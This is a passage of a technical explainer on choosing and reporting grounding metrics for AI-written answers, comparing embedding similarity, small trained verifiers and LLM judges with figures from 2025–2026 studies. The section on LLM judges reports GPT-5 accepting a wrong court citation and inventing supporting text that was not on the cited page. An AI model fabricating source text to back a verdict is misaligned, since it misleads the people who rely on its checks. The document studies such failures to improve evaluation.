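A better test would have people judge written answers of similar coverage from models trained with and without the copy-style examples. Long and colleagues do provide some evidence on where copying helps. They divided questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research, by whether the expert labellers had agreed from the start. Where the experts had agreed, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6%, compared with 76.8% for the same model simply told to keep to the passage. Where they had disagreed at first, the scores were 44.9% and 46.4%. If the evidence is ambiguous, the passage may contain no sentence that settles the question, leaving the model nothing useful to copy.

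## Choosing a verifier and reporting what it measures

In late 2026, developers who need a grounding metric mostly choose among embedding similarity, small models trained as verifiers, and LLM judges. Verifiers and judges can score an answer as a whole or one claim at a time. All three handle paraphrases better than K-Precision does, but each can score a claim as supported when the source only covers the same topic.

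### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. To use one as a grounding metric, a developer embeds the answer and each source passage separately and takes the highest cosine similarity between them:

score = max cos(answer, passage)

Because the vector reflects the meaning of the whole text, a paraphrase usually scores well, but so does a false statement about the same subject. *RAGShield* (2026), which deals with altered government documents, notes that changing "$15,000" to "$65,000" doesn't change a document's topic, so the vector hardly changes. Negation causes a similar problem. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", which in Czech differ by a two-letter prefix and would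 probably get a high similarity score.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how many false alarms this causes. The detector combined embedding similarity, an NLI model and a word-by-word similarity score, with a cut-off chosen to catch about 95% of unsupported answers.

| Collection | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
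| WikiBio (GPT-3) | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth (several models) | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval (ChatGPT) | 94.5% | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they don't fit the source at all. On HaluEval, whose false answers sound plausible, embedding similarity alone also flagged every supported answer. A larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because only about 19 of its 238 texts were accurate.

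GPT-4o mini, used as an LLM judge on HaluEval, wrongly flagged only 7% of supported answers. But it caught only 67% of unsupported ones, so comparing its false-alarm rate with the embedding-based detector's 100% exaggerates its advantage. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would wrongly flag about 78% of supported answers at the same catch rate, which is still far worse. Embeddings are useful for finding the passage that an answer might rest on, but a different method has to check whether the passage supports it. For amounts and dates, *RAGShield* recommends using a program to extract the numbers from both texts and compare them directly.

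### Small trained verifiers

A trained verifier reads the claim and the source together, so it can compare details that an embedding loses. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a widely used verifier with 770 million parameters. GPT-4 generated its training data using a procedure that produced realistic but subtle factual errors. The model learned from this data to check each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that merges several earlier datasets, at 400 times lower cost.

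MiniCheck's high scores for content-free filler show that training doesn't remove every shortcut. The cut-off also matters a great deal. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* compared five verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
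| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for attribution | 90% | 54% |
| Judge from the OpenScholar research assistant | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa trained on NLI | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore and DeBERTa differ mainly in how strict they are, although their results here look like opposites. Both produce a continuous score. The chance that a supported claim scores above an unsupported one was 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.90 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for GPT-4o. With suitable cut-offs, the three would perform about equally well on these data, so the researchers chose the small model because it was cheap to run.

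They set its cut-off with a method called split conformal prediction. A developer collects n answers that people have labelled unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and flags any new answer that scores no higher than the k-th, where

k = (n + 1) × target catch rate, rounded up

With 99 unsupported answers and a target of 90%, k is 90. If a new unsupported answer comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off.

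The guarantee fails if the new errors are harder to detect than the labelled ones. The researchers first set the cut-off using passages from the right paper that didn't contain the answer. The verifier scored these 0.20 on average. Unsupported SciFact claims averaged 0.50 because their passages were on topic, so a cut-off meant to catch 90% of errors caught only 37% of them. Setting the cut-off on harder examples restored the guarantee, but people then had more flagged citations to review.

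### LLM judges

An LLM judge reaches its verdict by following a written prompt. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a careful one. The judge must use only the passages provided and label each one as supporting the whole claim, supporting part of it, refuting it or being irrelevant. A passage about something else with the same name counts as irrelevant, such as one about a planet when the claim is about a chemical element. The judge may accept a claim only if the cited passages establish all of it. In one version, the program sends the prompt five times with the passages in different orders and takes a vote.

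The judge may not follow such instructions. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when a citation pointed to an unrelated case, but when it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

In one example, an opinion cited a case for the principle that courts must read statements in context. The altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence about context that wasn't there. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined involved similarly invented source text.

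A stricter prompt told the models to check the specific page and any quoted words. The table shows its effect on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

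Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more suspicious in general rather than more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Claude's catch rate rose 15 percentage points while its false alarm rate rose only one. The catch rates may be slightly too low, because a changed page can still support the claim by chance. In a small check, legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of the assumed labels.

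Developers can avoid many of these mistakes without a better model. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the claim contained a quotation, the quotation was not on the page, so a simple text search would have caught the error. Developers can also require the judge to copy the sentence it relies on, then search the source for that sentence.

Scientific evidence that is close but insufficient causes similar problems. *SIN-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a set of excerpts and figures from a paper was enough to support an answer. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 rejected all the easy negative examples, but only 25% and 21% of the near misses. The benchmark has only 84 verification items, so these percentages are rough. The models could also see the whole paper, and may have accepted some answers because other parts of the paper supported them. Newer models may do better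 on both tests.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Because long answers can mix supported and unsupported claims, developers often have a language model split them into individual claims before checking them. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that split different texts. Splitting the reference and checking the answer for each claim shows what the answer left out, while splitting the answer and checking the reference for each claim shows what the answer added. Attribution needs the second comparison, with the source in place of the reference, for the same reason that K-Precision suits grounding better than F1 does.

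Splitting an answer into claims can drop a conclusion that connects several facts, so the splitter should keep that conclusion as a separate claim. For example, if an answer advises people to call their provider because a charge may be reversible, one claim should include both the advice and the reason for it.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, rewrite claims without splitting them. Scientific sentences often make several points and cite a source for only one, which can lead both the search for evidence and the final verdict astray. Their method has three steps:

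1. Keep only the part of the sentence that the citation is meant to support.
2. Rewrite it with "The study" as the subject, so that it matches the perspective of the cited paper.
3. Put all the remaining points in one sentence, joined by "and", so that the verifier can see each of them.

The full method also used an LLM to find evidence. On a dataset of 1,444 citations labelled by people, it raised macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) by an average of 12% for small encoder models and 10% for LLMs. Most of the gain came from better evidence. However, the first step, which rewrites the claims, may delete an unsupported addition instead of exposing it, so people should compare a sample of rewritten claims with the originals.

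### How much verifiers disagree

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit comments. They checked 2,000 claims from its answers against three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it only listed as sources, and eight similar ones that it had retrieved but not shown. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck found no support in any of the three for 28.8% of the claims. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, found no support for 11.0%.

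Both verifiers flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. MiniCheck flagged 79% of the claims that the judge flagged, but the judge flagged only 30% of the claims that MiniCheck flagged. Their agreement was moderate on the quoted comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and barely above chance on the comments that users never saw, with a kappa of 0.09.

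The audit had no human labels for these claims, so it can't show which verifier was more accurate. Reddit Answers rewrites comments heavily, so MiniCheck may have rejected accurate paraphrases. Alternatively, the judge may have accepted comments as support when they were only on the same subject. Human labels for a sample of the 402 claims that only MiniCheck flagged would do much to resolve this.

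Verifiers also disagree about scientific citations. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, the share of citations flagged as unsupported in the same set of answers ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. On 300 of these citations, agreement about which ones to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, calculated as twice the number of citations that both verifiers flag, divided by the sum of their separate totals. The same calculation for the two Reddit verifiers gives 2 × 8.7 / (28.8 + 11.0) = 0.44.

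Error rates from a public benchmark can't correct such figures. DeBERTa rejected 75% of the supported claims in SciFact. At that error rate, it would have flagged at least 75% of the citations in the AI-written answers, but it flagged less than 20%. A vote among verifiers can't correct the figures either, because the verifiers may share a bias. Their disagreements are still a good guide to which claims people should check.

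### Benchmarks since AttributionBench

Papers from 2026 still cite AttributionBench for its finding that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but the error analysis by Li and colleagues remains useful. They examined more than 300 mistakes that GPT-3.5 made without fine-tuning. In over 66% of them, the model overlooked details or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen a whole web page while the model had only an excerpt, so a fair test gives the verifier the same evidence as the annotators.

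No single benchmark has taken AttributionBench's place. LLM-AggreFact covers general checking against documents, while several newer benchmarks cover research agents that cite live web pages. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The judges' confidence intervals on factual support all overlapped, so the benchmark gives little reason to pay for the most expensive one. However, six LLM judges supplied the reference answers, so a bias they shared with the judges under test would not count as an error.

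The labelling judges disagreed more often about whether a source was relevant than about whether it supported the claim, typically when the source was on topic but the claim was wrong. Scoring relevance and support separately therefore helps. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* describes a 2026 study of research agents by Onweller and colleagues, in which links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the claims accurately reflected those pages much less often. Ambiguous labels also substantially changed the rankings of verifiers in a 2025 study of 14 benchmarks by Seo and colleagues, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (2026).

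Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is the wrong standard for citations. A science-fiction script may entail a statement about inertia, but a physics textbook would be a better source. An entailment check that is given only the cited passage can't detect that the system also had the textbook available. Some statements also need no citation, such as those that only repeat the question.

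Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5 with all the retrieved passages in view. Their metric correlated at 0.73 with these ratings, compared with 0.41 for an older entailment metric. Part of that gap comes from the underlying model. The older metric used T5 and theirs used GPT-4o, and a support check that also used GPT-4o reached 0.61.

CiteEval is a good choice for improving citations, but it measures something broader than attribution. It also excludes from its rating any statement that comes entirely from the model's own knowledge, whereas AIS would count that statement as unsupported. A developer who wants to know whether a metric measures support or copying needs labels for support alone.

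### Three kinds of overlap bias

Several recent papers report that LLM judges have a bias related to overlap, but not all of these papers are about overlap between an answer and its source.

| Texts that overlap | What the judge decides | Bearing on attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and source | Whether the source supports the answer | Direct |
| Document and search query | Whether the document is relevant to the query | Suggests a risk |
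| Machine-written and human-written summaries | Which summary is better | Little |

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how language models rate a passage's relevance to a search query. They added a sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence only mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" as examples of words, and another was the query itself. When they added the query itself, Gemma 3 4B gave most of the irrelevant passages the highest possible rating, while Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B were fairly resistant.

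A judge that rates a passage as relevant because it contains the query's words might also rate a claim as supported because it shares words with its source, but the experiment didn't test this. All four models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The more immediate danger is that a system may use such a judge to select its sources and pass on passages that repeat the question without answering it.

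Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked nine models with up to about 12 billion parameters to choose between a human summary and a machine-written one. Most of them preferred the machine's summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one. A summary can differ from the human version and still copy the article word for word, so this doesn't mean that the models prefer less copying. Part of the pattern is also expected, because the researchers counted a preference only if the model chose the same summary in both orders, which is harder when the two are nearly identical.

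### A reporting procedure

The following procedure gives readers enough information to tell whether a grounding metric measures support:

1. Collect answers from the system that the metric will be used on, and divide them into copied and reworded answers of similar length.
2. Have at least two people judge whether the source supports each answer, without seeing the metric's score. They should see the full source, not just the sentences that seem to support the answer. In a user study in *eTracer* (2026), people who saw only supporting sentences highlighted made the right decision on 23.4% of the statements they should have rejected. Highlighting contradicting sentences as well raised this to 51.9%.
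3. Report the metric's accuracy separately for copied and reworded answers, with and without support.
4. Report the same results for a plain overlap score such as K-Precision. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) also keeps overlap scores to detect heavy copying and empty evidence, but warns against using them to rank systems by faithfulness.
5. Report accuracy on edited pairs, where one version has support and the other doesn't.
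6. Name the verifier and its version, and give the prompt, the cut-off, the size of the claims and the evidence it received. Repeat the test when any of these changes, or when the system that writes the answers does.

The baseline and the edited pairs reveal different weaknesses. In the chest radiograph study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, a word-based baseline had a higher overall score than every LLM that had not been given extra training. But on pairs that differed only in the patient's report, it scored exactly 50%, lower than all of those LLMs.

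Each of the four groups needs enough answers. If a metric is right on a share p of n answers, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 answers and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.078, or about 8 points either way. Halving it requires 400 answers. For the difference between two groups of 100 answers at about this accuracy, the margin is about 11 points, so a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

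If copied but unsupported answers make up 5% of the output, finding 100 of them takes about 2,000 labels. If half of all answers are copied, labelling only the copied ones reduces this to about 1,000. Labelling only answers the metric has already flagged would be faster still, but would make the metric seem better at catching errors than it is.

The table shows how a report might look for an imaginary verifier, with 100 answers in each group.

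| Group | Verifier correct | K-Precision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, supported | 96% | 98% |
| Copied, unsupported | 62% | 10% |
| Reworded, supported | 80% | 25% |
| Reworded, unsupported | 94% | 95% |

Suppose that 45% of ordinary answers are copied and supported, 45% are reworded and unsupported, 5% are copied but unsupported, and 5% are reworded but supported. The verifier would then be right 93% of the time and K-Precision 89%. Their overall accuracy would differ by only four points, even though it differs by more than 50 points in the two smaller groups. The verifier does measure support, but it still accepts 38% of the copied answers that are unsupported.

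The same labels can turn the share of answers that a verifier flags into an estimate of how many are really unsupported:

unsupported share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If a verifier flags 18% of answers, catches 60% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the estimated share of unsupported answers is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 16%. A stricter verifier that catches 90% and wrongly flags 25% would flag about 35% of the same answers, but the formula would still give about 16%. This correction works only if the error rates come from a random sample of the same system's answers, or if the developer weights each group of answers by its share of the output.
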